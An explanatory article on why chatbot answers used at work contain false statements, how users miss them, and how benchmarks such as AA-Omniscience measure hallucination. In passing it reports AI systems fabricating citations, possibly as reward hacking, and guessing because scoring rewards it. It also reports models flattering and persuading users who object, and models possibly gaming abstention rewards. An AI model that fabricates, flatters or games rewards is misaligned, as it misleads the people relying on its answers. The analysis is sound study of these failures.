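# Errors in chatbot answers used at work: how they arise, get past users and are caught

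## From a chatbot's answer to a finished document

A chatbot is a computer program that replies to typed requests in ordinary prose. The ones common in offices, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, run on a large language model, a statistical model that developers train on an enormous quantity of text. Given some text, the model computes how probable each possible next word or word fragment is. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the reply is complete. With no other tools, a chatbot draws only on the request and the patterns its model learned in training. It can't look up files or web pages as it writes, and the model contains no information about events after its training ended.

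Many chatbots use retrieval, in which software searches the web or a company's files before the model answers and gives the model what it finds. The reply can then include that day's news and links to the pages the software found. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) write in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* that well-designed retrieval grounds answers in verified material. But the model still generates its reply a fragment at a time, including the sentences followed by links.

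In August 2026, 53% of American employees used AI at work at least a few times a year, according to Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* tracker; 32% used it at least a few times a week and 16% daily. Daily use was 29% in finance and 24% in professional services. *AI and Time at Work* (Lazer, Uslu and colleagues, 2026) found that 45% of workers surveyed that summer used AI at least monthly. Both surveys covered all AI tools, not just chatbots. The most common uses are ones in which a chatbot's false statement can end up in a document. Among people who use AI at work, 51% use it for writing and editing and 49% for search or research, according to an earlier Gallup report, *Organizational AI Adoption Jumps Six Points* (Kemp, 2026). Frequent users say they now spend less time on both searching and writing, according to *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (Kemp, November 2026).

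### A paragraph in a memo

In an invented example, an analyst at a consulting firm has a client who is thinking of buying a maker of supermarket freezers. The analyst asks a chatbot for the size of the market, its growth, the leading supplier's share and the share of imports, each with a source. The chatbot replies with a fluent paragraph that puts the market at €2.1 billion, citing a trade association's annual report, and growth at 6% a year, citing a study from a research institute. It gives the leading supplier 31% of sales, with a link to a market survey, and adds that it found no reliable figure for imports. The analyst pastes the paragraph into a memo, tidies the wording and drops the line about imports. A manager skims the memo an hour before it is due. The client receives it as the firm's work, with no indication of which sentences came from a chatbot.

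Now suppose that the association's report exists, but its €2.1 billion covers all commercial refrigeration, and that the institute never published any such study and growth is nearer 2%. Both of the chatbot's statements are then hallucinations, which are plausible statements by a chatbot that are false or not supported by the source they should be based on. The €2.1 billion figure has an unsupported citation, a reference to a real source that does not say what the answer claims. The growth figure has a fabricated citation, a reference to a case, paper, quotation or page that does not exist. Searching for the title may be enough to expose the fabricated citation, but somebody has to open the report and read the right table to catch the unsupported one. The reply about imports is an abstention, in which a model declines to answer or says that it does not know.

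Verification means checking a statement against something other than the answer that contains it. Opening the association's report counts as verification, but rereading the paragraph does not, however attentively the analyst reads. The detection rate is the share of wrong statements that a user identifies as wrong, so it is 50% if the analyst picks out one of the two wrong figures.

Reliance is letting an answer affect one's decision or finished work. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes reliance, which is something people do, from trust, which is something they feel. A hurried analyst can distrust a chatbot and still use its figures. Overreliance is accepting a wrong answer, as the analyst did with the growth rate. Underreliance is rejecting a correct one, as the analyst would have done by striking out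 the 31% on general suspicion. An analyst who deleted everything a chatbot wrote would never overrely on it, but would get no use from it. *From Process to Evidence* (Williams, 2026), a paper on lawyers' use of AI, therefore measures appropriate reliance by both how often people accept correct output and how often they catch incorrect output.

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's suggestion instead of looking for evidence oneself. Ibrahim and colleagues treat it as one of several proposed explanations for overreliance, which also include lack of time. It is impossible to tell from the pasted paragraph alone which of these was the cause.

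### Four steps, and the one that researchers measure

The analyst had several chances to stop the two errors before the paragraph reached the client. Blanchard and colleagues reviewed experiments on people using AI for tasks, and distinguish skepticism, verification and reliance. They split verification in two because a person can try to check an answer and still miss the error. This gives four steps: doubting an answer, trying to check it, checking it successfully, and changing what one does.

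Users can doubt a chatbot's answer and still accept it, or check it and still miss the error. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, planted misinformation in a chatbot's replies to 77 people, and those who overrelied most tended to accept it despite hesitating. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of 36 people overseeing AI agents, participants tested the agents' code and looked over the results, but none of their checks could have revealed a hidden defect. Their confidence stayed level from task to task, while their success at finding defects varied a good deal. Similarly, the analyst might click the link, see that the association's report exists, and go back to the memo reassured.

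The evidence on the gap between the last two steps is less clear. *EduPanel* (2026) asked experts to judge an AI system's assessments of teaching videos, some with planted errors. The experts caught 44% of the planted errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct outputs, so they could tell the two apart to some extent. But they revised their own ratings about as rarely when the AI was right (17% of the time) as when it was wrong (21%). This suggests that what people think of an answer is only loosely connected to what they do next. It isn't clear evidence that they ignored errors they had found, because keeping one's own rating is a reasonable response to a bad suggestion.

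Blanchard and colleagues describe two ways an analyst can come to doubt an answer. Something in it may look wrong, such as a growth rate that is implausible or conflicts with a figure the analyst remembers. Or the analyst may know that certain kinds of content, including citations and numbers, should be checked however good they look. The second way matters because a well-written false figure may show no sign of being wrong. However, none of the studies in the review compared different kinds of content, so nobody has shown that analysts come to doubt answers this way in practice.

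The review's main finding is that researchers measure reliance more often than verification or skepticism. All 18 studies in its table examine reliance. Ten examine only that, six also examine verification, and two also examine skepticism, but none examines all three. The experimenters mostly tried to make people doubt or check, then measured whether the final answer changed and inferred from that whether people had doubted or checked.

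The number of wrong answers people accept does not show why they accepted them. Suppose participants in an experiment accept 60 of 100 wrong answers. The result would be the same if they never doubted those 60, if they doubted them but had no time to check, or if they checked every one against the wrong page. A remedy for the first problem would do little for the third. Successes are also ambiguous, since a person can reject a wrong answer without verifying anything. Liu and colleagues similarly object that measures based on final outcomes cannot distinguish reasoned reliance from blind compliance.

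### Counting the errors that survive

The steps lend themselves to some simple arithmetic. Let n be the number of statements that a document takes from a chatbot and p the share of them that are wrong. Let c be the share of the wrong statements that the user checks, and d the chance that a check exposes the error. The expected number of surviving errors is then

n × p × (1 − c × d)

Here n × p is the number of errors that arrive, and c × d is the detection rate. How often users doubt an answer and try to check it determines c, and the quality of the check determines d. For the fourth step, the formula assumes that the user corrects every error found.

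Suppose the finished memo contains 40 statements from the chatbot, each with a 5% chance of being wrong. (The 5% is an assumption; measured error rates differ greatly between tools and tasks.) If the analyst checks half of the wrong statements, and a check catches the error four times in five, then 40% of the errors are caught. On average, the chatbot makes two errors and 1.2 of them remain in the memo. Each statement has a 3% chance of being both wrong and missed. If errors are independent, the chance that the memo has no missed errors is 0.97 to the power of 40, or about 30%. Roughly seven such memos in ten therefore go to the manager with at least one error.

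Independence is a strong assumption, because one misread report can make several figures wrong at once. If errors always came in pairs that were either both left in or both removed, the average would still be 1.2, but the chance of a memo having at least one would drop to about 46%, and each affected memo would have more errors.

If the manager's skim leads to a check on one in ten of the remaining errors, and those checks also work four times in five, the average falls only from 1.2 to 1.1. The analyst has more room to improve, mainly by checking more of the errors rather than by checking them better. Perfect checks on half the errors would still leave one in the memo, while the same imperfect checks on all of them would leave 0.4. Because c counts only the wrong statements, an analyst who can guess where errors are likely can achieve a higher c in the same half hour.

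Other researchers have done similar multiplications. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) multiplies a model's rate of overconfident answers by the rate at which people rely on confidently worded ones. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) models the chance of detecting an error as rising with the effort a worker puts into checking. Lijo (2026) does the same in *Counting the Bandages*, using a convenient curve. On that curve, if finding an error takes five minutes on average, five minutes of checking finds 63% of errors and ten minutes finds 86%, so the second five minutes add only 23 percentage points.

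The count doesn't reflect the severity of errors or include omissions. A wrong growth rate and a wrong page number each add one to the total. Williams separates errors present in a text, such as a misquoted source, from missing material that should be there, such as a controlling precedent that a legal draft never mentions. If the chatbot left out a pending ban on the freezers' refrigerant, the analyst could check all 40 statements without discovering the ban, and would have to repeat some of the research to find it.

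### How a better tool can leave more errors

A tool with a lower p improves the finished work as long as c and d stay the same. They may not, because people who expect fewer errors have less reason to look for them.

A more accurate tool can lead to a worse document if its user checks less carefully. If a tool gets 5% of its statements wrong, 1,000 statements will contain 50 errors. A wary user who catches 90% of them leaves five, so 0.5% of the statements end up wrong. If a better tool gets only 1% wrong, there are ten errors, but a user who has relaxed and catches only 20% of them leaves eight, or 0.8%. The user would have to catch more than half of the better tool's errors to end up with fewer than before.

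Lijo works out how much a sensible worker would check, weighing the minutes spent on checking against the later harm from an error that gets out. Such a worker checks until the chance of a remaining error falls to a fixed threshold. The threshold depends on how long errors take to find and how much worse they are later than now, but not on how good the tool is. A better tool therefore makes the work faster but leaves the chance of a remaining error the same, until the tool's own error rate drops below the threshold and checking is no longer worthwhile.

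If we apply this to each statement in the example, with a threshold of 0.5%, the ideal worker catches 90% of the first tool's errors and 50% of the second's, so 0.5% of statements end up wrong with either tool. For 0.8% to end up wrong, the worker must be mistaken about the tool, though the mistake need not be large. On Lijo's equations, a worker who believes that the better tool errs 0.625% of the time, when the true rate is 1%, will catch only 20% of its errors. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) likewise uses workers' misperception of what an AI can do to explain when a better one fails to produce better joint work.

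Lijo also tested an AI model as the reviewer of short financial briefs drafted by another AI. A wrong figure appeared in 30% of the drafts. When Lijo told the reviewer the true rate, it let no wrong figure through. When Lijo told it the rate was 3%, it looked up nothing in 29 of 40 reviews, and 22.5% of the briefs still had a wrong figure after review. It corrected the error whenever it looked up a line that exposed it. In the formula, d stayed high but c fell sharply. The reviewer was following costs written into its instructions, so the test is only weak evidence of how people behave.

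The closest evidence on people comes from hiring. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to assess 44 résumés and gave some of them algorithmic recommendations of randomly varied quality. Recruiters with the higher-quality AI judged the applications less accurately than those with the lower-quality AI. The recruiters with the lower-quality AI put in more effort and time, according to the abstract held by the Innovation Growth Lab. This matches the pattern in the example. However, the AI recommended candidates rather than writing prose, and the experiment measured accuracy over whole applications, so it doesn't provide a value of c or d for an analyst finishing a memo.

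## Why chatbots make false statements that read like true ones

Developers build a language model in two stages, both of which can lead to errors. In the first, pretraining, a program gives the model a stretch of text, compares the model's probabilities for the next word with the word that actually follows, and adjusts the model to make that word more probable. The program repeats this over an enormous amount of text. In the second, post-training, developers adjust the model further so that it answers questions helpfully and makes fewer false statements.

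### Plausible text and rare facts

Pretraining teaches a model which text is likely. Likely text is usually also true when many documents state the same fact, as they do with the capital of France. But the growth rate of the market for supermarket freezers may appear in only one trade report. From thousands of other market reports, a model learns how sentences about growth are worded and that the figure is usually a small percentage, but it learns very little about the figure for freezers. This process produces figures like the 6% in the analyst's memo.

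In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, a freely downloadable model, for the birthday of Adam Kalai, the first author, and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

Some errors are copies of falsehoods in the training text. Kalai and colleagues argue, however, that pretraining would produce errors even if every sentence in that text were true. They compare writing statements with an easier task, sorting statements into valid and invalid ones. Suppose half the statements on a list are true and half are false ones picked at random. Any language model can sort the list, because it assigns each statement a probability. Statements above a cutoff count as valid and the rest as invalid, where the cutoff is 1 divided by the number of possible false statements. The theorem is then:

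share of generated statements that are false ≥ 2 × share of the list sorted wrongly − V/E − δ

V is the number of valid statements the model could make, and E is the number of false ones. V/E is small when there are many ways to be wrong, as with a birthday, which has one right date and 364 wrong ones. The last term, δ, is the gap between the total probability the model gives to statements above the cutoff and their total probability in the training text. Pretraining tends to make this gap small, and a model with a small gap is calibrated in a weak sense.

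The proof deals with two kinds of sorting mistake. The first is a false statement above the cutoff, which has a fair amount of probability, so the model will sometimes write it. The second is a true statement below the cutoff, which the model has failed to learn. A calibrated model still gives about the right total probability to everything below the cutoff, much as a forecaster can know that it rains on three days in ten without knowing which three. Because the model can't distinguish the true statements in this group from the false ones, most of that probability goes to false ones.

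Suppose a birthday never appeared in training, and a model spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates. Every date falls below the cutoff, so the model labels them all false and is wrong about the half of the list that is true. Its error rate is therefore one half. Twice that is 1, and V/E is 1/364, so by the formula at least 99.7% of the dates it writes will be wrong. The actual share is 364 out of 365.

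A model could avoid all such errors by answering "I don't know" to every question. But it would then predict its training text badly, because that text is full of specific dates, so pretraining would make that answer less likely.

### Facts that appear only once

Kalai and colleagues estimate how many facts a model fails to learn with a method that goes back to Alan Turing, based on how many items appear exactly once. If one in five of a birdwatcher's sightings is of a species seen only once, roughly one in five future sightings will be of a new species. Similarly, if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong just after pretraining.

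The exact theorem subtracts some corrections, which matter when there is little data. With 100 million training examples, the guaranteed minimum for a calibrated model falls only from 20% to about 18%. With 10,000 examples, the corrections are so large that there is no guaranteed minimum. The theorem also assumes that facts are arbitrary, so that knowing some people's birthdays doesn't help predict anyone else's. Market figures don't quite fit this assumption, because a model can learn patterns such as that freezer sales rarely double in a year. This makes its wrong figures more believable.

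Fabricated citations, for which chatbots are notorious, fit the argument less well. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the same team's revised version in *Nature*, notes that most publications are mentioned in several places, such as CVs, journal sites and other papers' reference lists. Few should therefore count as facts seen once. The team attributes the fabrications to neural networks storing titles less reliably than a database would. Rarity may still play some part. *New sources of inaccuracy*, an article in a Harvard journal on misinformation, mentions a test in which only 0.6% of ChatGPT's references were fabricated when the questions concerned science with a broad, settled consensus.

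### Tests that reward guessing

Post-training reduces hallucination but leaves a lot of it. Kalai and colleagues blame the tests developers use to compare models. Most of these tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it.

Suppose a model has a 60% chance of being right. Under right-or-wrong marking, guessing scores 0.6 points on average and abstaining scores 0, so guessing is better. If a wrong answer loses 3 points, guessing scores 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 on average, so abstaining is better. In general, if a wrong answer loses L points, guessing is better only when the chance of being right exceeds L/(1 + L).

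| Points lost for a wrong answer | Average score for a guess with a 60% chance of being right | Chance of being right above which guessing pays |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6 | 0% |
| 1 | 0.2 | 50% |
| 3 | −0.6 | 75% |
| 9 | −3.0 | 90% |

A penalty for wrong answers is not enough by itself to discourage guessing. If a wrong answer loses only one point, a model with a 60% chance of being right should still guess. Of ten widely used tests that Kalai and colleagues examined in 2025, nine gave no credit for abstaining and the tenth gave partial credit. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) adds that the argument that tests reward guessing is stronger for multiple-choice tests, where even a blind guess has a decent chance of a point, than for open-ended questions.

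In the *Nature* version, the team tried a simple safeguard on four models, including OpenAI's GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Each model answered every question twice, judged whether its two answers agreed, and abstained if they did not. On 4,326 factual questions marked right or wrong, the safeguard reduced false answers for all four models but also lowered their scores, GPT-5's from 49% to 42%. When the researchers wrote the marking scheme into the question, the safeguard raised the score under every scheme they tried. When each error lost 3 points, all four models scored below zero without the safeguard, so they would have done better by answering "I don't know" every time. The experiment shows that ordinary marking gives developers a reason to reject a useful safeguard, but not how much hallucination has come from developers pursuing higher scores.

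*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) gives more direct evidence that rewards matter. Researchers trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, with a reward that scored an admission of uncertainty as highly as a correct answer. Before this training, the model rarely declined to answer. Afterwards it declined to answer 55% of the questions in one test, mostly ones it would otherwise have got wrong, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from 22% to 40%.

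The evidence on citations is more mixed. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) put 900 questions on law, science and medicine to 12 freely downloadable models from different stages of training. Post-training raised the rate of fabrication from 4.8% to 56.7%. Asking for citations raised it sharply in post-trained models, but not in most models that had only been pretrained. This fits the idea that training rewards answers that look well sourced. However, Naboulsi had predicted that post-training would raise fabrication most where the incentive to fabricate was strongest, and it did not. A simpler possible explanation is that post-training teaches models to do what users ask, including supplying citations.

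### Objections, and whether hallucination is avoidable

Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025) argue in *Incentives or Ontology?* that incentives are not the underlying cause. In their view, a transformer, the type of network behind today's chatbots, only continues patterns in text and has no internal way to detect when it lacks the facts. Better marking might change how often it writes "I don't know", but would not enable it to detect when that answer is needed. They conclude that only an outside check can eliminate hallucination, and they report perfect results from a system that blocks any answer not supported by a structured database of facts. The system works only for questions that its database covers, which would probably not include questions about the market for supermarket freezers.

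They are right that nothing in the basic process compares a sentence with the world. Their stronger claim, that a model has no basis for deciding when to abstain, is hard to reconcile with *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*. If the model tested there had no usable signal of its own uncertainty, it would have been just as likely to withhold right answers as wrong ones. Kalai and colleagues also cite research showing that activity inside a model helps to predict whether its answer is correct. Astral Codex Ten's *Shameless Guesses, Not Hallucinations* goes further and cites findings that features associated with deception become active while a model hallucinates. These signals are imperfect, but a model can still use them to make fewer errors by abstaining.

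Some researchers argue that hallucination is mathematically unavoidable. *Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption* (Bowen Xu, 2025) summarizes another team's proof that for any language model there is some possible world in which it makes infinitely many errors. It also describes a reply by Suzuki and colleagues, who show that enough good data and suitable methods can make the probability of an error arbitrarily small. Xu accepts this reply only where future questions resemble the training data. He argues that in an open world they may not, so any system that generalizes will sometimes generalize wrongly.

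OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (Kalai and colleagues, 2025) argues that models can avoid hallucinating by abstaining. It describes a simple system that never hallucinates because it answers a fixed set of questions from a database, does arithmetic with a calculator, and otherwise replies "I don't know".

These positions conflict less than they seem to. *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability* (2026) shows that in some domains any program forced to answer every question must sometimes be wrong. A program allowed to abstain can avoid errors, but it may have to answer far fewer questions. Xu makes a similar point with a machine that knows that 1 + 1 = 2 and that doubling a number means adding it to itself. Nobody wants that machine to reply "I don't know" when asked for 1 × 2. The practical question for someone using a chatbot at work is therefore how many useful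 answers they would lose to get fewer false ones.

Companies that sell chatbots may not accept that trade-off. InfoQ (2025) quotes a reader who calculated from OpenAI's figures that more than half of one model's replies would be "I don't know", and who doubted that anyone would use it. KRWG (2026) reports that Hao Peng of the University of Illinois expects models trained to say "I don't know" to learn to game that reward too. Both objections concern the remedy rather than the diagnosis. The first supports the diagnosis, because customers who abandon a chatbot for answering "I don't know" reward guessing, as the tests do.

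### When the model can search

Retrieval helps with rare facts, such as the growth rate of freezer sales, because the model can read them on a retrieved page and doesn't need to have learned them. But errors can still occur during the search, when the model reads the results, and when it writes the answer.

The search may bring back the wrong page. A search for the freezer market could return a report on household freezers, on another country or from five years ago, and the model could repeat its figure accurately. Ambiguous requests make this more likely. Kalai and colleagues imagine a user who asks about phones, meaning landlines, and gets an answer about cellphones. What the model learned in training still matters. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, point out that a model has to understand a question's context and acronyms to search well, and that models sometimes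 fail to search when they need to. Even a specialized collection doesn't solve the problem. Naboulsi cites error rates of 17% to 33% for commercial legal research tools that search a database of cases before answering, and observes that a tool may fail to retrieve the right case even when it has access to it.

The model may also misread the right page, which would explain the €2.1 billion in the analyst's memo. A model can easily attach a figure to the wrong row, year or currency because it generates a summary the same way it generates any other text. Including the extract in the prompt makes its figures much more likely to appear in the summary, but no separate step checks the finished sentence against the table.

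Finally, the model may add a claim that no page supports. Suppose the report gives the size of the market and the leading supplier's share, and the chatbot adds that new energy rules are driving growth. Market reports often contain such a sentence, so the model is likely to produce one. If the link to the report comes at the end of the paragraph, it appears to support all three claims.

Kalai and colleagues stress that their argument about marking applies equally to models that can search, because when a search finds nothing useful, guessing still scores better than admitting that the search failed.

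### Old facts, leading questions and chance

Some false statements in chatbot answers were once true. A model may repeat an old figure even when a newer one was published before training ended, because the old one may have appeared far more often in its training text. Bowen Xu classifies such errors as outdated knowledge rather than hallucination, because the model has learned its text correctly. But a client who reads a memo that presents an outdated market share as current is still reading a false statement. Searching helps only if the software finds the newer page and the model uses it.

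A question with a false premise can also cause errors. Suppose the analyst asks what a research institute's 2025 study found about freezer sales, and there was no such study. In ordinary writing, findings usually follow a question like this, so a description of findings is a likely continuation. To correct the user, the model has to depart from that pattern. The closest evidence comes from Naboulsi, who included 300 questions that had no correct citation, so any citation a model gave was fabricated. The models almost never abstained, even when the instructions allowed it. They were smaller than the leading commercial chatbots, which may do better.

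A chatbot is also more likely to give an answer that the user has suggested, as when an analyst writes "growth is about 6%, isn't it?" Post-training can strengthen this effect. Developers often train models on people's choices between pairs of answers, and *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability* cites research suggesting that people sometimes prefer an agreeable or well-written answer to a true one. Objecting to an answer doesn't reliably produce a better one. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* describes chatbots that apologize for an error and then make another. It also describes a study of Boston Consulting Group professionals in which the model responded to their objections with flattery and other attempts at persuasion.

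Chance also contributes to errors, because the software usually picks each word fragment partly at random, favoring likelier ones. The same question can therefore get different answers. If a model gives the correct growth rate a 60% probability and the software follows those odds exactly, about four in ten analysts who ask for it will get a wrong figure. When no answer is much likelier than the rest, the model may give a different one each time, as with Kalai's three birthdays. But a falsehood that is common in the training text may appear in the answer every time.

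### Why the wording gives no warning

None of these causes reliably makes an answer sound less certain. Models learn grammar, a professional tone and the layout of a reference from countless examples, so they get these right almost every time. But they may have seen a particular study mentioned only once, or never. A fabricated citation can therefore have a believable author, title and year, in the correct format. Scientific American's *AI's Bullshitting Obscures Who's to Blame for Its Mistakes* says that "nothing about the process checks whether the text is true".

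A model's wording sometimes reflects its uncertainty, as in the chatbot's remark that it had found no reliable figure for imports. But the model also learns phrases such as "I think" as text to produce, and training doesn't necessarily tie them to its chance of being right. Post-training can even weaken the connection. In a multiple-choice test of GPT-4 that Kalai and colleagues reproduce, the model's probabilities closely matched its accuracy after pretraining, but less closely after post-training. *I-CALM* (2026) cites research showing that training on human feedback can make a model's language more overconfident. Marking answers as simply right or wrong also favors a precise guess. "September 30" might earn a point where "sometime in autumn" would not, even though the vaguer answer is more likely to be true.

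Retrieval errors are just as hard to detect from the wording. If the model receives a page about the wrong market, it summarizes that page as fluently as it would the right one and adds a working link. In the memo, the 6% growth rate attributed to a nonexistent study reads just like the correct 31% market share in the next sentence.

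## Kinds of error and how often they occur

Errors are rarely obvious from the wording of an answer, so the table lists eight kinds roughly in order of how much effort a reader needs to find them. Some take a single web search, while others take an hour with the source document. The examples continue the invented memo about supermarket freezers. The last kind is different because users find it by comparing the answer with their own draft.

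| Kind of error | Example | What exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| Fabricated citation | The answer cites a growth study that no institute published | Searching for the title |
| Altered quotation | A trade association wrote that demand "may soften", and the answer quotes it as "will soften" | Finding the passage and comparing the words |
| Wrong figure | Growth was 2.4%, and the answer gives 4.2% | Looking up the number in a reliable source |
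| Unsupported citation | The answer cites a real report for €2.1 billion, but that figure covers all commercial refrigeration | Opening the report and reading the right table |
| Outdated fact | The answer names a chief executive who left in the spring | Looking for something newer than the cited page |
| Dropped condition | "Shops can claim a grant for new freezers", when only small shops can | Reading the text around the passage |
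| Omission | A summary of a supplier's annual report leaves out a lawsuit over faulty compressors | Reading the whole report |
| Changed meaning | The analyst wrote that sales "may have peaked", and the chatbot's polished version reads "have peaked" | Comparing the new text with the old |

Outdated facts are hard to catch because checking the cited source confirms them. If an answer gives a former chief executive's name as the current one, an analyst who opens the cited page finds the same name there, and has to look for a page the answer didn't cite to see the error. Dropped conditions are similar, because if an answer says shops can get a grant but leaves out who qualifies, the source does mention the grant and the claim is true of some shops. Omissions are hard to catch because the answer contains no statement about the missing information to check.

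If a chatbot changes the meaning of a sentence while polishing an analyst's draft, the analyst can compare the two versions in a minute. A manager who sees only the polished version has nothing to compare it with, and outside sources can't show that the sentence misstates what the analyst believes.

### Finding and writing

Some of these errors occur in finding information, so the fact is wrong before the model writes the sentence. Fabricated citations, outdated facts and figures that a model recalls wrongly are usually of this kind. Others occur in writing, when the model has the right material from a web page or the user but doesn't reproduce it accurately. Altered quotations, dropped conditions and omissions are writing errors whenever the source was in the model's prompt. An unsupported citation can be either kind.

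A model can be good at one of these tasks and mediocre at the other. CodingFleet's *AI model hallucination rates 2026*, a software vendor's blog post, compares models' scores on AA-Omniscience, a test of factual recall, with their scores on a test by the company Vectara that checks summaries against their source documents. Claude Opus 4.7 had the second-best recall score among the models compared, but its hallucination rate on Vectara's test was 12.0%, worse than GPT-5.5's 9.3% and more than twice GPT-5.4 Mini's 5.5%. A firm that mostly wants its own documents summarized would therefore choose badly if it relied on the recall test.

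### What AA-Omniscience counts

AA-Omniscience is a widely quoted source of hallucination rates, which people often misread. Jackson and colleagues built it at Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. They had an AI agent draw 6,000 questions from authoritative sources on 42 topics in fields such as business, law, health and software engineering. Each question has a short, exact answer. For example, one asks for the heating value of a type of coal coke in million Btu per short ton, which is 24.8. The models being tested can't search the web and are told to answer only if confident. Another AI model grades the answers. For the coke question, it counts 25 as partly correct, 28.0 as wrong, and a reply such as "I'm not certain" as no attempt.

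The test produces three numbers:

accuracy = right answers ÷ all questions

hallucination rate = wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + partly correct answers + questions not attempted)

net score = 100 × (right answers − wrong answers) ÷ all questions

The hallucination rate covers only the questions a model doesn't answer correctly, and measures how often it gives a wrong answer instead of declining to answer. A model that answers almost every question correctly could still have a rate of 100% if it guessed at the few it got wrong.

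Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the results page for a version revised in October 2026, gives Claude Fable 5.1, an Anthropic model, an accuracy of 68% and a net score of 46. The model therefore answered 68 − 46 = 22% of the questions wrongly and left about 10% unanswered or partly answered. Its hallucination rate, the share of the questions it didn't get right that it answered wrongly, was 22 ÷ 32, or about 69%. Anyone who took the 69% for the share of its answers that were wrong would overestimate its errors about threefold.

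Even specialist publications make this mistake. The DeepLearning.AI article *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* defines the rate as incorrect answers divided by total answers. It gives Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview an accuracy of 54% and a rate of 88%, which can't both be shares of the same total. Under the correct definition, the model gave wrong answers to 88% of the 46% of questions it didn't answer correctly, or about 40% of all questions.

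### Comparing models

Any two of the three published numbers are enough to calculate the share of wrong answers. The table shows this share for four models, and its last column excludes partly correct answers.

| Model | Version of the test | Right | Wrong | Hallucination rate | Wrong as a share of right and wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | First | 39% | 49% | 81% | 56% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | First | 16% | 22% | 26% | 58% |
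| Claude Fable 5.1 | First | 67% | 24% | 73% | 26% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Revised | 68% | 22% | 69% | 24% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Revised | 59% | 5% | 11% | 7% |

Claude 4.5 Haiku, a small model from 2025, and Claude Fable 5.1 gave wrong answers to similar shares of the questions in the first version, although their hallucination rates were 26% and 73% respectively. Haiku's rate was low because it declined most of the questions it couldn't answer correctly. But it could answer so few questions correctly that more than half of the answers it did give were wrong. The last column matters more than the hallucination rate to someone about to paste an answer into a memo.

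A model's hallucination rate can also rise while it answers more questions correctly. According to Artificial Analysis (2026), Fable 5.1 answered 67.2% of the first version's questions correctly, against 65.4% for its predecessor, Fable 5, but its hallucination rate was 72.6%, against 63.6%. As a share of all questions, wrong answers rose only from 22.0% to 23.8%. The newer model attempted more questions, gaining about two right answers and two wrong ones per hundred, and its net score stayed the same.

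Google's Gemini 4 models are much more cautious. Gemini 4 Carbon answered fewer questions correctly than Fable 5.1 but gave less than a quarter as many wrong answers. Gemini 4 Argon had a hallucination rate of 4%, so whatever its accuracy, it answered at most 4% of all the questions wrongly.

Whether Carbon or Fable 5.1 is better depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. The net score subtracts one point for each wrong answer, which gives Carbon 54 and Fable 5.1 46. If it subtracted three points, Carbon would score about 45 and Fable 5.1 would score 2. Fable 5.1 scores higher only if a wrong answer does less than about half as much harm as a right answer does good. That might be true for someone brainstorming who will look everything up later, but it is unlikely to be true for an analyst whose memo goes to a client within the hour.

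OpenAI's models are closer to Anthropic's than to Google's in how often they answer wrongly. On the leaderboard that Jackson and colleagues kept for the first version, GPT-6 Astra has a net score of 44, one point above Fable 5.1. The three most accurate models were all Claude models, and the lowest of them scored 65%, so GPT-6 Astra's accuracy was at most 65%. It therefore answered at most about 21% of the questions wrongly, slightly fewer than Fable 5.1.

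Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, had a hallucination rate of 59% on the revised version, and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol had a rate of 55%, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). Only Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's newest model, had higher accuracy than GPT-6.2 Astra. If that comparison includes Fable 5.1, GPT-6.2 Astra got at least 68% of the questions right and at most about 19% wrong.

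These shares don't predict how many statements in an ordinary memo will be wrong. Jackson and colleagues tried candidate questions on models from many developers to make sure the final set was hard. When Artificial Analysis (2026) revised the test, it removed questions that had become too easy and added new ones, and most models' scores fell as a result. A test maintained this way will always produce many errors, however good models become. This test also covers only part of the classification, because models answer from memory in a few words and have no source to misquote or document to summarize.

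### Right once, wrong the next time

Models also get easy questions wrong. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a Google study published in November, tested 18 models on 544 easy prompts, in groups of four close variants. One prompt shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the color of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The researchers wanted tasks that were simple to explain, easy for people without special knowledge, and surprising for a leading model to fail.

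The top five models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, and they succeeded at least once in every group of closely related task variants. But they were right every time, across repeated runs and all variants, in only 80.5% to 92.4% of the groups. Rojas (2026), in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*, ranks GPT-6.2 Astra first on this stricter measure, followed by GPT-6.2 Sol and Google's Gemini 4 Neon. Even GPT-6.2 Astra made at least one error in about one group in 13. For the weakest of the 18 models, the share of groups with at least one success was 80 percentage points higher than the share with success every time.

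An analyst who tries a chatbot on a few familiar questions before trusting it with a report runs the single-try version of this test. But small failure rates add up over a whole document, as they did in the 40-statement memo.

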